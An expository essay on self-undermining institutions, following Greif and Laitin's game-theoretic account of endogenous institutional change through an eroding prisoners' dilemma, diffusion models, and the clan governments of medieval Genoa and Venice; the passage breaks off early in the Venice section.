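# Self-undermining institutions and how institutions change from within

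## Why a stable institution seems unable to change itself

Through its ordinary working, a self-undermining institution slowly narrows the range of conditions under which people find it worthwhile to comply with it, while a self-reinforcing institution widens that range. Social scientists use the two terms to explain how a form of government, a trading custom or a public programme can last for generations and then give way after a disturbance it would once have survived, or after no disturbance at all. The economist Avner Greif and the political scientist David Laitin gave the idea its game-theoretic form in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004). Game theorists, who study mathematically choices whose results depend on what other people choose, already had a good account of why institutions last, but it seemed to leave no room for an institution to change from within.

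### Institutions that rest on expectations

People in the United States drive on the right. The law requires it, but Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, explain the pattern by what drivers expect of one another. Each driver keeps right to avoid a collision, because she expects oncoming drivers to keep right. By doing so she confirms what they expect of her, so the pattern continues. Keeping left would work just as well. A law telling men to drive on the right and women on the left would not, because even a driver who expected everyone else to obey it would have no good reason to obey it herself. On Massachusetts highways, the written rule differs from the one drivers follow. The speed limit is 65 miles an hour, but drivers widely ignore it. Police sometimes stop a car doing 85 but never one doing 68, and drivers choose their speed by what they expect the police to do.

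Greif and Laitin define an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organisations that together produce regular behaviour and that no one can change alone. Beliefs and norms motivate people to comply. People learn from the rules what situation they are in and what others will probably do. Organisations, such as a court or a council, affect which beliefs and norms can last. Other theorists, including the political scientist Randall Calvert, define an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. Greif and Laitin avoid that definition because it would rule out asking whether a particular institution has stopped being an equilibrium.

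An institution is self-enforcing when each person does best by complying, given that the others are expected to comply. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Driving on the right meets this condition even in a single encounter, but many other institutions require a sacrifice now in return for good treatment later. Theorists study these as repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice each period and can respond to what others did before. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a person values the next period's payoff relative to the present one. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 coins next year like 90 coins today. At 0.3, they are worth only 30, which makes a quick gain from cheating much more attractive.

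The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Muslim world, kept one another honest by reporting cheats in their letters and refusing to deal with them. Greif and Kingston argue that even a merchant with no grievance of his own had reason to join in, because an ostracised merchant had no reputation left to lose and could be expected to cheat again. The punishment was therefore self-enforcing, as was the honesty it protected. This matters for any institution that relies on threats, since a threat that nobody would have reason to carry out does not deter.

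### The objection from Hall and Taylor

Hall and Taylor (1996), in *Political Science and the Three New Institutionalisms*, surveyed the main schools in the study of institutions and found that the rational choice school explains persistence well but change poorly. People who benefit from an institution have reason to keep it up, so it continues. But people who might replace it have to start from where they are, which on this theory is probably a Nash equilibrium, and it is then hard to see why they would agree to leave it. Hall and Taylor called this a contradiction in the approach.

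Greif and Laitin accept the criticism as basically fair and state the conclusion more sharply. In a self-enforcing institution, each person's behaviour is the best reply to everyone else's. Nobody gains by deviating, so nobody does, and this confirms the expectations behind the behaviour. Any change must therefore have an exogenous origin, meaning one outside the institution. Endogenous change, which the institution's own effects produce, looks like a contradiction in terms.

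The argument has two gaps, whether or not one accepts Greif and Laitin's theory. A Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from deviating alone, so a group whose members would all be better off under another arrangement might still move together. People can also build change into an arrangement from the start, by agreeing that its terms will change if some uncertain event occurs. Greif and Laitin concede this in a footnote, but set it aside because, they argue, people usually do not foresee the long-run effects of the institutions they live under. Much of their theory depends on this claim about what people know.

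### Conditions that an institution alters

A model of an institution usually has variables and parameters. Variables are what the model explains, such as whether a ruler respects his subjects' property. Parameters are conditions the model treats as fixed, such as the number of people and their wealth, patience and taste for risk. The analyst works out which behaviour is self-enforcing at those parameters and, if the parameters later change, works it out again.

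Greif and Laitin object to this procedure because institutions affect far more than the dealings they govern. They influence people's wealth, identity, knowledge, location and occupation, all of which modellers treat as fixed. A quasi-parameter is a condition that people treat as fixed from day to day but that the institution's own working slowly changes. Small changes in it do not alter behaviour at once, because people do not notice them or do not grasp what they imply. Whether a given condition is a parameter or a quasi-parameter is a question of fact, to be settled case by case.

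This third category removes the contradiction. On any particular day, people make their decisions with the quasi-parameters fixed, so Hall and Taylor's reasoning holds and nobody has cause to deviate. Over decades, however, compliance itself changes the quasi-parameters, and with them the range of conditions under which people have reason to comply. An institution can therefore be self-enforcing, because people's current incentives favor compliance, and also self-undermining, because compliance gradually weakens those incentives.

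An institution can reinforce itself even as its benefits shrink, and Greif and Laitin use public pensions to show this. A successful scheme helps old people live longer and gives younger people less reason to have children who would support them in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the payoff that people can expect from the scheme falls. But the old now make up a larger share of the population, so political support for the scheme grows and it becomes harder to remove.

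Greif and Laitin illustrate undermining with a model of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. A ruler in this model keeps power through a winning coalition, drawn from a wider pool of people who have some say in choosing a leader. The smaller the coalition is relative to the pool, the more loyal its members are and the longer the ruler lasts. But long rule gives people in the pool who are outside the coalition a reason to emigrate. As they leave, the coalition becomes a larger fraction of the remaining pool, and its members become less loyal. Greif and Laitin infer that such a dictatorship weakens one of its own supports by staying in power.

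They also argue that an institution survives in the long run only if the way it works does not, on balance, narrow the range of conditions in which it is self-enforcing, and that constant narrowing is enough to bring it down. The second claim needs a qualification, because a range that shrinks by ever smaller steps may settle at a size that still includes present conditions. The institution is then weaker but does not fall.

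### Why people go on complying

Quasi-parameters can drift for a long time only if people do not adjust to every small movement. The folk theorem in game theory partly explains why they do not. Under the same conditions, many patterns of behaviour can be self-enforcing, and any one of them can generally remain so across a broad range of conditions. A small shift therefore usually leaves the old behaviour self-enforcing, but game theory alone does not settle whether people will keep to it. Greif and Laitin give three reasons why they do: limited knowledge, limited attention and the difficulty of coordinating on anything else. Habit is a fourth, though they mention it only in a footnote.

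Classical models assume that players understand the whole situation, or at least attach the correct odds to whatever they cannot see. A real merchant cannot observe how patient his partner is or what other offers he has, but he can learn the customary rule for dealing with partners. Greif and Laitin compare such a rule to a market price, which sums up what many buyers and sellers privately know, because the rule lasts only if people acting on their own information find it worth following. They draw on a proof by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that players who know only their own payoffs and discount factors can still learn to predict one another, provided that their initial guesses give some chance to what actually happens. Customary rules supply those guesses. The proof assumes that people revise their beliefs by the laws of probability, which they may not do, but Greif and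 Laitin reply that people who reason otherwise arguably need the rules even more. In either case, someone who relies on a rule and sees others behaving as usual has no sign that the underlying conditions have changed.

People have limited attention, and following a rule frees it for other matters. They may therefore miss a change they could have detected by looking, and the few who notice it may gain nothing by telling the others. Herbert Simon, the theorist of limited rationality, made the point that habits also direct attention to some parts of a situation and away from others.

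Even if everybody notices the problem, they still have to agree on what to do instead. When there are several workable alternatives and no shared expectation about which one people will choose, the safest guess is that others will keep to the old pattern. Someone also has to organise the change, and everyone would prefer that someone else did. Those who would lose from a particular alternative resist it. These obstacles also explain why people so often fail to change together, even though a Nash equilibrium leaves that possibility open.

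While people still benefit from complying, these reasons explain why they stay with one self-enforcing pattern when others are available. Once complying no longer benefits them, the reasons explain only why change is delayed until enough people find out.

A hypothetical example shows how this sort of erosion can end in a sudden break. Suppose that honouring a pact is worthwhile for anyone whose discount factor is at least 0.5, that every member's is 0.8, and that each year the pact operates raises the threshold by 0.02 without anyone noticing. For fifteen years the members behave exactly as they did at the start. In the sixteenth, the threshold reaches 0.82 and honouring the pact is no longer worthwhile for any of them. The drift also makes the pact more vulnerable to shocks. A shock that cut everyone's discount factor to 0.7 would do no harm in year five, when the threshold is 0.60, but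 would end the pact in year twelve, when it is 0.74.

Greif and Laitin therefore expect institutional change to look like what the political scientist Stephen Krasner called punctuated equilibrium, with long quiet periods and abrupt crises, even where the underlying process is gradual. If people can observe the quasi-parameter and understand its importance, they may change the rules deliberately. If they cannot, change has to wait for people willing to risk departing from custom, or for someone who understands the situation better than the rest. People usually don't start afresh afterwards, because they still have their old beliefs, norms and organisations. They often respond with institutional refinement, adding new rules or organisations to a failing institution to restore the old behaviour.

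### Design, selection and shock

Other theorists explain institutional change as deliberate design. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described levels of rules, with everyday rules at the bottom and rules for making rules above them. People who dislike the rules at one level bargain at the level above, and the rules change when a coalition large enough under the higher rules expects to gain. Bad rules can survive such bargaining because of a problem of trust, which the economist Daron Acemoglu points out. The powerful might accept compensation for giving up a privilege, but once they have given up their power, they cannot hold anyone to the promise to pay. Greif and Kingston object that accounts of this kind treat enforcement as a separate matter, and so cannot explain why drivers obey some rules but disregard the Massachusetts speed limit. They still count intentional reform as one of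 the two main causes of institutional change. The other is that an institution stops being self-enforcing, because of either outside shocks or its own quasi-parameters.

Evolutionary accounts explain institutional change without a designer. The economist Armen Alchian argued that competition removes badly organised firms whether or not anyone understands what is wrong with them, and Friedrich Hayek extended the argument to groups and their rules. This works well for firms in competitive markets, though it assumes that some deeper institution keeps the competition going. It works less well where several arrangements are stable. In eighteenth-century Britain, private individuals underwrote marine insurance at Lloyd's coffee house, while in France, Holland and the United States joint-stock corporations displaced private underwriters. Each arrangement lasted once established, though the transaction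 was the same. Selection also requires a rival that does better, but an institution can undermine itself without one.

Outside shock is the hardest of these explanations to tell apart from self-undermining, because some outside event accompanies almost every collapse. Historians of politics often attribute major turning points to such events. Greif and Laitin accept that shocks matter, but argue that the way an institution works helps to determine how large a shock it can take. They cite Kathleen Thelen's comparison of the parties that dominated Sweden and Italy after the Second World War. The Swedish party had kept its position through successful policies and the Italian one through patronage. When both eventually lost at the polls, the Swedish party survived because it could still recruit on its record, while the Italian party virtually collapsed as scandals over its patronage came into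 the open.

The comparison suggests that we could separate the two explanations by showing that an institution fell to a disturbance of a kind and size it had earlier withstood, and that the quasi-parameter had moved in between. Greif and Laitin's main example is medieval Genoa, where clans that had kept the peace without any foreign threat later went to war, also without one. Without such evidence the theory is too easy to apply, since after any collapse a historian can find some condition that had been deteriorating. Greif and Laitin warn that the theory will remain partly tautological until researchers test its implications on cases other than the ones used to build it.

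## A game in which cooperation wears itself out

Greif and Laitin use the prisoners' dilemma, game theory's standard model of the temptation to cheat, to illustrate how an institution erodes. Two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives b. If only one defects, the defector receives b + e and the cooperator loses k. If both defect, neither receives anything. Since b, e and k are all positive, a player who considers only the present round does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

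The players meet repeatedly, and in the usual version the payoffs never change. Greif and Laitin change only this assumption, letting each round of mutual cooperation raise or lower b slightly for the next round, which makes b a quasi-parameter. The institution in the model is the shared belief that both players will cooperate.

### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose first that b is fixed. Each player cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on always defects. No punishment in this game is harsher, because a player who always defects never receives less than zero. With a discount factor of δ, a player who keeps cooperating expects b + δb + δ²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). A player who defects receives b + e at once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore self-enforcing when

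b/(1 − δ) ≥ b + e, which rearranges to δ ≥ e/(b + e).

The fraction e/(b + e) is the lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds. It falls as the benefit of cooperation grows and rises with the temptation to cheat. The loss k does not appear in it, because a player who is sure her partner will cooperate does not expect to suffer that loss.

Suppose b starts at 10, e is 4, and the discount factor is 0.4. The threshold is initially 4/14, or 0.286, well below the discount factor, so cooperation holds. Each round of cooperation lowers b by 0.5, but in every period the players see the current b and assume it will stay the same. The table also shows the reinforcing version, in which each round of cooperation raises b by 0.5.

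| Period | b, eroding | Threshold, eroding | b, reinforcing | Threshold, reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.286 | 10 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.308 | 11 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.333 | 12 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.364 | 13 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.400 | 14 | 0.222 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 0.421 | 14.5 | 0.216 |

In period 8 of the eroding version, cooperating and defecting are each worth 10, so cooperation just holds. In period 9, cooperating is worth 9.2 and defecting 9.5, so both players defect. They now get nothing, although mutual cooperation would still have paid each of them 5.5 a round. Cooperation ends because its future gains no longer make up for the immediate gain from cheating.

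Suppose the players' discount factor drops to 0.35, perhaps because a war makes the future less certain. Cooperation would survive a drop in period 0, when the threshold is 0.286, or in period 5, when it is 0.348, but not in period 6, when it is 0.364. If the drop came in period 0 and lasted, cooperation would end in period 6 instead of period 9. An outside event can therefore hasten a collapse without being its only cause.

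In the reinforcing version, a drop to 0.35 is harmless at any time. A drop to 0.25 would end cooperation in period 0 but not from period 4 onwards.

Greif and Laitin prove that if b falls by the same amount each round without the players knowing, cooperation eventually ends, whatever the discount factor and the starting value of b. Cooperation can last if the falls get smaller each round. If b fell by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, it would never drop below 9 and the threshold would never pass 0.308, so a pair with a discount factor of 0.4 would cooperate for ever.

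### Players who know about the erosion

The players' ignorance in this model is hard to accept. A player's own payoff is among the easiest things in the game to observe, and someone who has seen it fall eight times in a row would probably expect it to fall again. Greif and Laitin therefore also analyse players who know exactly how b will change.

When cooperation reinforces itself, players who foresee the rise in b have more to lose by defecting, so they cooperate at somewhat lower discount factors. In the example, the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can start drops from 0.286 to about 0.272. A pair with a discount factor of 0.28 would begin cooperating if they foresaw the growth in b, but not otherwise.

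Greif and Laitin conclude that when cooperation erodes, players who know this will not cooperate at all. Since b keeps falling, joint cooperation must stop at some point. In its last round neither player has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. The round before then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to period 0. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, describe this reasoning for any prisoners' dilemma with a known final round. Threatening to retaliate in that round deters no one, because both players will defect in it anyway. On this argument, the informed pair never cooperates, although the ignorant pair does so for nine rounds.

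How far cooperation unravels, though, depends on what each player knows about the other. Suppose one player knows about the erosion and her partner does not. He will cooperate through period 8 and defect in period 9, and she wants to defect just before he does. With a discount factor of 0.4, she does best by cooperating through period 6 and defecting in either period 7 or period 8, which are equally good for her. The pair therefore loses one or two rounds of cooperation out of nine. For cooperation to unravel completely, each player has to know about the erosion, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this too, and so on without end.

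Real people do not reliably reason their way back to the first round either. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled earlier laboratory experiments with a new one, all with a known last round. They found that the terms of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, whereas the backward argument predicts no cooperation on any terms. The payoffs in these games were fixed, so the results bear on the backward reasoning but not directly on erosion.

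### Taking turns

The proof also assumes that mutual defection is the only option once joint cooperation stops. In the model as Greif and Laitin describe it, b falls only after rounds in which both players cooperate, so it does not fall if the players take turns, one defecting and the other cooperating in each round.

Suppose k is 1 and the players are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.8. They plan to cooperate jointly from period 0 through period 8, when b reaches 5.5, and then to take turns, so that each alternately gains 9.5 and loses 1. If either departs from the plan, both defect permanently. In period 8, the player who will have to give first could gain 4 by defecting, but she would forfeit a future worth 14.7 to her, so she cooperates. Her partner has even more to lose and cooperates too. Neither player gains by defecting in the earlier rounds either. Joint cooperation can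 therefore last nine rounds even though both players know from the beginning when it will end.

Milchtaich and Weiss report a general result by the economists Benoit and Krishna that a known end does not destroy cooperation if the one-shot game has equilibria with different payoffs for each player. Players can then reward good conduct with a better equilibrium and punish bad conduct with a worse one. The one-shot prisoners' dilemma has only one equilibrium. But players in the eroding game face an endless future after their last round of joint cooperation, and that future can consist of taking turns or of mutual defection, which can serve as the reward and the punishment.

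Taking turns does not always work. At the original discount factor of 0.4, plain alternation fails because the player who gives first would lose only 2.1 in future payoffs by defecting. Tossing a coin before each round to decide who gives would sustain only two rounds of joint cooperation. If k is 14 or more, Greif and Laitin's conclusion stands, because the player who gives loses at least as much as the other gains, so the pair gains nothing from taking turns. It would also stand if b fell over time regardless of what the players did, until taking turns was no longer worthwhile. The proof shows only that joint cooperation cannot last for ever, and that it cannot begin if nothing better than mutual defection can follow it. This is narrower than the claim that foreseen erosion rules out cooperation.

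### Fitting the model after the fact

The example shows how serious the charge of circularity is. Suppose a historian knows only that two parties cooperated for nine rounds and then stopped. A fall in b of 0.5 a round would explain this. So would a constant b of 10 with a temptation e that starts at 4 and grows by a third of a unit each round, since the threshold again reaches 0.4 in period 8 and passes it in period 9. So would a sudden drop in the discount factor to 0.28 in period 9, with no erosion of the institution. The historian cannot distinguish these explanations from the date of the collapse alone, but could with evidence about b, e or the discount factor from before the break.

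Greif and Laitin answer that a model built to explain one aspect of a society should also have implications for others, which researchers can test. They suggest a test based on marriage but do not carry it out. If the government of medieval Venice weakened the clans while that of Genoa strengthened them, marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa. This would be a real check, because they did not use marriage records to build the model. But it would be a weak one, because they had already chosen the two cities for their different outcomes, and almost any account of why Venetian clans grew less hostile would predict more marriages between them. Testing the theory on new cases, which they also call for, would be more demanding.

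The theory also does not explain which institutions erode. In the game, whether b rises or falls is assumed, and everything else follows from that assumption. Greif and Laitin concede that they have not explored which features of an institution lead to reinforcement or erosion. They conjecture that institutions tend to reinforce themselves at first and undermine themselves later. At the beginning, people are unsure whether others will comply, and each success makes them more confident. Slow changes in the quasi-parameters take longer to have an effect.

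Adding a little doubt to the game makes the conjecture more precise and makes k matter. Suppose a player thinks that her partner will probably carry on cooperating but may defect from now on. With k at 1 and the other numbers as before, to cooperate herself she needs to be at least 27 per cent sure of him in period 0, 43 per cent in period 4, 75 per cent in period 7 and certain in period 8. Early successes can raise her confidence faster than the fall in b raises this threshold, so the pact may grow safer for a time. But b can keep falling until even certainty is not enough. The pact has this life cycle only if b falls, and the conjecture does not explain why b should fall in most institutions.

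### Repeated games and dynamic games

Strictly speaking, a game whose payoffs depend on past play is a dynamic game, and players who understood it would consider how today's choice affects tomorrow's payoffs. Greif and Laitin use repeated games as a stand-in, in which the players treat the present payoffs as permanent and the analyst changes the payoffs from one period to the next. They defend this as closer to how people see the world, since a dynamic game would require more information and calculation than people can manage. They say their general argument rests on the difficulty of thinking through such situations and does not depend on the prisoners' dilemma, but they admit that the theory would benefit from a more explicitly dynamic treatment.

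The defence is plausible for slow, obscure changes such as shifts in a population's makeup, but much less so for a payoff that players see every round. It also leaves out players who foresee only some of the consequences. Dynamic versions are sometimes feasible. Some theorists model groups that consider the later consequences when they choose their institutions, and Milchtaich and Weiss had already solved a reinforcing game with far-sighted players and a known end.

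In one of their versions, unbroken cooperation makes players care about each other. After each round, a player gives less weight to her own payoff and more to the group's average, and any defection makes everyone selfish again. With the earlier payoffs and k at 1, defecting on a cooperator brings a player 14, but the average for the pair is only 6.5. If the weight on her own payoff shrinks by a fifth each round, she values defection at 10.3 after three rounds of cooperation, slightly above the 10 she gets from cooperating. After four rounds she values it at 9.6 and would not defect even in the final round. If both players know the game will last five rounds or more, they can cooperate throughout.

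Greif and Laitin hold that self-reinforcing cooperation is most fragile at the start. Milchtaich and Weiss find that it can also break down in the middle, when fewer future periods remain to give players a reason to cooperate and goodwill has not yet grown enough to make up for this. They prove that, under certain conditions, cooperation that holds in the first and last periods holds in every period. Without those conditions, one bad period in the middle may undo cooperation throughout, because players who foresee it have less reason to cooperate earlier. The model improves on Greif and Laitin's treatment of foresight, but it does not help predict which institutions will erode, because it still assumes that cooperation builds goodwill.

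### From two players to a population

In a two-person game, the collapse takes one round. With many people, some deviate before others, and the institution may hold or collapse depending on whether they find followers. DellaPosta, Nee and Opper (2017) model this process in *Endogenous dynamics of institutional change*. They ask how people who break the formal rules can gain enough followers to change them, even when the law is against them at first.

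Each person in their model looks at his neighbours. In the form in which Ruef (2017), in *Ecological and Rational Choice Models of Endogenous Change*, restates the equations, complying is worth A(1 − N) and deviating is worth B × N × (1 − f). N is the share of neighbours who already deviate, and A and B are the weights people give to complying and deviating. The last term, f, is the punishment that a person expects from the state, judging by what has happened to him and to his neighbours. Deviating becomes the better choice when

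N > A/(A + B(1 − f)).

If A and B are equal and f is 0.5, a person deviates once more than two thirds of his neighbours do. If the state stops punishing, so that f is zero, he deviates once more than half of them do. In the theory, officials tend to accommodate a practice many people have adopted, so the expected punishment falls as deviation spreads, and so does the share of deviating neighbours needed to persuade the next person.

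*Endogenous Dynamics of Institutional Change* illustrates the theory with the growth of private manufacturing in two municipalities of China's Yangzi delta after 1978, and with the spread of gay bars in San Francisco in the 1960s and 1970s. It also includes a computer simulation of many interacting agents. According to Ruef, a successful deviation in the model typically spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The rise comes much later when people expect heavy sanctions, and the practice does not spread at all when they see little value in deviating.

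The model describes how an institution gives way better than Greif and Laitin's game does, but it is not a model of self-undermining, because compliance never weakens itself. If no neighbour deviates, deviating is worth nothing and complying is worth A, however long the institution has lasted, so nobody has a reason to deviate first. Deviation grows only once something has started it. The two ideas can be combined, however. If the ordinary working of an institution slowly reduced A from 1 to 0.25, with B at 1 and f at 0.5, the share of deviators needed to start a cascade would fall from two thirds to one third. A small group of rule-breakers whom the institution could once have contained might then bring it down.

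Ruef also points out that people in the model can only comply or deviate, whereas in practice several new arrangements often compete, as different kinds of health insurance plan did in the United States from the 1970s. He compares the model with one from organisational ecology, the study of how populations of organisations grow and decline, in which deviators compete with one another but also lend one another legitimacy. The ecological model gives the same S-shaped curve for different reasons. In San Francisco, it puts more weight on the conservative heterosexual businessmen who owned many of the early gay bars and benefited from the acceptance that drinking places already had. Ruef doubts that researchers can use evidence to decide between the two models, because legitimacy, competition and expected punishment are hard to measure over the long periods in which institutions change.

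## Clan government in medieval Genoa and Venice

The eroding game assumes that cooperation reduces its own benefit. Checking whether this ever happened in a real institution requires records that cover several generations. Greif and Laitin use records from Genoa and Venice, two Italian ports that grew rich on Mediterranean trade. In both cities the leading families chose the rulers and held them to the law. Genoa fell into repeated civil war, while Venice remained a republic until 1797. Greif and Laitin argue that Genoa's institutions undermined themselves and that Venice's reinforced themselves.

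### Peace between two armed clans

In the eleventh century Genoa belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, but a civil war in Germany kept the emperors from protecting its merchants. Merchants prospered abroad if they had privileges, such as a quarter in a foreign port, lower customs duties or legal rights. Mediterranean rulers granted these to cities whose fleets they feared or needed. Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association that elected consuls for limited terms. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, controlled much of the military force the commune needed, and the commune won privileges on a large scale only when both took part.

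Greif argues in *Building a State*, the Genoa chapter of his *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006), that peace between these clans rested on mutual deterrence. Each clan held back because the other was armed, war was expensive, and war would end the pirate raids from which both profited.

As a simplified example, suppose that the city's privileges bring in V a year and joint piracy brings in 10, and that two clans split both equally. A clan that strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The winner takes all of V from then on, piracy ends, and the war costs the attacker the equivalent of 3 a year. Peace is then worth 0.5V + 5 a year to each clan, and attacking is worth 0.6V − 3. The clans stay at peace as long as V is no more than 80.

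If V rose to 100, each clan would have to spend enough on towers and followers to cut the attacker's chance of winning to 58 per cent. New privileges would bring each clan an extra 10 a year. If the extra defence cost more than that, neither clan would want the privileges, even though they would make the city richer. Greif proves a similar result in a fuller model, in which privileges also make piracy less profitable because Genoa could not raid places that had granted them. When the clans have to arm to keep the peace, they acquire fewer privileges than would maximise the city's income.

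The history of neighbouring Pisa supports this. Pisa had at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population, but by 1154 it held privileges from Byzantium to Spain. Genoa had no known privileges in Byzantium, Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. A single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and had no rival to deter. In Genoa, clans were building fortified enclaves by 1143, in the middle of a long peace.

The lists of consuls also fit this account, though less neatly. Members of both clans served between 1102 and 1105, while Genoa was winning privileges in the Crusader states. The Manecianos then took control of those eastern holdings and kept the income. New privileges would have brought them little except higher defence costs, and after 1122 they practically left the consulate to the Carmadinos. This would explain why Genoa joined the First Crusade but sent its fleet to Spain instead of joining the Second,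 although trade with the East was more lucrative. The Manecianos held only 18 per cent of the posts before 1122, and the Carmadinos 13 per cent afterwards, although Greif says that each clan in turn dominated the consulate. He answers that smaller families in each clan's following served alongside it. The other leading families did change at the same time.

### The emperor's threat and its removal

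In 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to restore imperial control over northern Italy. The Genoese hurried to build walls. Greif argues that the threat also gave each clan less reason to seize the city. In the example, suppose a united city could hold the emperor off, but a clan ruling alone would lose a quarter of its income to him. Attacking would then be worth 0.45V − 3, which is less than peace at any level of V, so the clans could safely acquire more privileges.

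They did so at once, and in 1154 both clans served on the consulate together for the first time in forty-nine years. By 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In the only notary's register that survives from those years, long-distance trade in the best year was fourteen times its 1155 level.

The threat from the emperor ended suddenly. Genoa had promised him a fleet to invade Sicily in 1164 and had the ships ready, but he never came. Civil war had resumed in Germany, and cities in Lombardy had formed a league against him. That year the Genoese clans went to war with each other. They fought mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94, and the victorious Manecianos controlled the consulate for most of the time between. In the example, if V was 40 before the threat, peace was worth 25 to each clan and an attack 21. If V had reached 120 by the time the threat ended,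 peace was worth 65 and an attack 69.

The clans could not easily avoid fighting by bargaining. A clan that was ready to fight would demand a larger share of the income, but it could use that money to hire more soldiers, which might leave its rival worse off than if the rival had fought. Neither clan could propose giving up privileges, because ordinary Genoese lived by trade and would have sided with the other clan.

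This is the best evidence for self-undermining in Genoa's history. The city faced no foreign threat before 1154 or after 1164, but it was at peace in the first period and in civil war in the second, after its wealth had grown. However, the wealth grew because the emperor came. Had he stayed in Germany, the clans would presumably have gone on refusing new privileges, and V would have remained at a level where deterrence worked. Greif acknowledges that an outside change drove this quasi-parameter. The consulate itself contributed by rewarding clans for arming, recruiting clients and raising their members to avenge one another. In Greif's model, arms keep the peace, so they undermine it only if they also make people readier to fight. He thinks they did, but the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence on trade.

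### The hired ruler

In 1194 another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for his own attack on Sicily. If the city refused, it would lose the privileges he had promised there, and Pisa might gain them. The Carmadinos withdrew from the commune and threatened to set up a rival one. Greif infers that, after the collapse of 1164, they no longer expected a foreign threat to hold the city together, and wanted a new form of government before they would contribute. The emperor's agent proposed a podestà, an outsider who would govern the city, and the consuls accepted. When this podestà died on the Sicilian campaign, the Genoese appointed another without consulting Henry. He threatened to treat them as rebels, but they kept the office.

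A podestà usually served for one year as military commander, judge and administrator, and brought his own soldiers and judges. Historians disagree about how he kept the peace. Vito Vitale saw him as a professional administrator and thought the gains from cooperation kept the clans together. But those gains had existed under the consuls too, and had not prevented war. Jacques Heers emphasised the podestà's military force, but that does not explain why no podestà made himself dictator.

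Greif argues that the podestà succeeded because he was weak and well paid. Suppose each of two clans can field 100 men and the podestà 40. A clan that attacks the other then faces 140 men, but the podestà cannot take the city himself, because the clans together have 200. A clan might offer him money to join its attack, but he could not rely on the promise, because once the clan ruled the city it would pay him no more than it would cost to fight off his 40 men. The commune would pay him a high wage at the end of his term, provided that no clan had taken over, so he did better by defending whichever clan was attacked. He would not fight 100 men alone, so the attacked clan had to fight too, and his help made fighting worthwhile for it.

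The Genoese also tried other ways to keep clans from winning over the podestà. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, do business or socialise in the city, and he moved his lodgings from quarter to quarter. A council drawn from the different districts chose him, so that no clan controlled the choice. After his term he stayed for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and then he and his soldiers had to leave for several years. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so a good reputation could bring him another post.

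Pisa's experience suggests that the office of podestà could not work without a balance between clans. Pisa had a podestà from 1190, but by 1199 the Visconti had regained power and controlled the office. In Genoa, long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, about twice the rate of the previous three decades. By 1314 it was more than forty-six times its 1160 level.

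### How the podestà's peace ended

The arrangement worked only while the clans were roughly equal. If one clan in the example grew to 150 men while the other stayed at 100, the podestà's 40 men would no longer be enough to stop it. Each clan therefore had to keep pace with its rival, and any clan that pulled ahead could hope to win control of a city that grew richer every year. The podestà had no reason to disarm them, because his pay depended on a balance between the clans and he would be gone within a year or so.

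The clans therefore went on fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and teaching their members a duty of revenge. They gave commoners money in return for support, and overseas trade was open to every resident, so families outside the clans also grew rich. In time these families organised armed factions, and the popolo, as Italians called the non-noble citizens, became a political force. The clans created alberghi, groups of families that joined by contract and took a common surname, usually that of the strongest clan.

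Greif's figures for this hardening of clan loyalties come from before and after the rule of the podestàs, so they do not measure change during it. In one scribe's register from 1155–64, 88 per cent of overseas contracts were written in public places such as churches and markets. In another's from 1186, 90 per cent were written in private places, mainly merchants' houses. This suggests that people no longer felt safe in public, but 1186 was eight years before the first podestà, so it is evidence of the damage from the civil wars that the new government inherited. Greif also reports that about thirty alberghi dominated the city by the fifteenth century, after the system had fallen. For the years in between, he relies on descriptions of what the clans did.

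The podestà's system came under strain at the end of the thirteenth century and fell gradually. In 1311 the city submitted to the king of Germany, hoping that a strong military ruler would restore order. Greif dates the system's end to 1339, when the popolo rose up and installed their own ruler, Simone Boccanegra, as the first doge of Genoa. Neither of the two old clans had won a final victory over the other. Over the next two hundred years Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars, and in 1381 it lost a war to Venice. It had no lasting political stability until Andrea Doria founded an aristocratic republic in 1528.

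The podestàs probably contributed to this, since the peace they kept helped to enrich the families that formed the popolo. But they also faced a conflict between the pope and the emperor, which the city had not caused. Greif also does not identify a shock that the podestà system survived early on but not later, as he does for the consuls. The case for self-undermining is therefore weaker here. The podestà system does show the risk in institutional refinement, because the Genoese had added a new officer to a government of armed clans and left the clans as they were.

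### Venice's doge and Great Council

Venice began with a single ruler, the doge, and its clans fought for centuries to control the office. Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, find that every doge between 810 and 1032 was related to another doge. In 1032, after a revolt against the ruling family, the silk merchant Domenico Flabanico became doge. From then on, doges could not choose their successors and had to accept the decisions of a court of two judges.

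In 1172 a doge of Venice returned from a disastrous expedition against the Byzantine empire, and a mob killed him. The leading merchants then created an elected parliament, the Great Council. The doge now had to consult six councillors, who answered to the council, on all important decisions. By 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without their approval.

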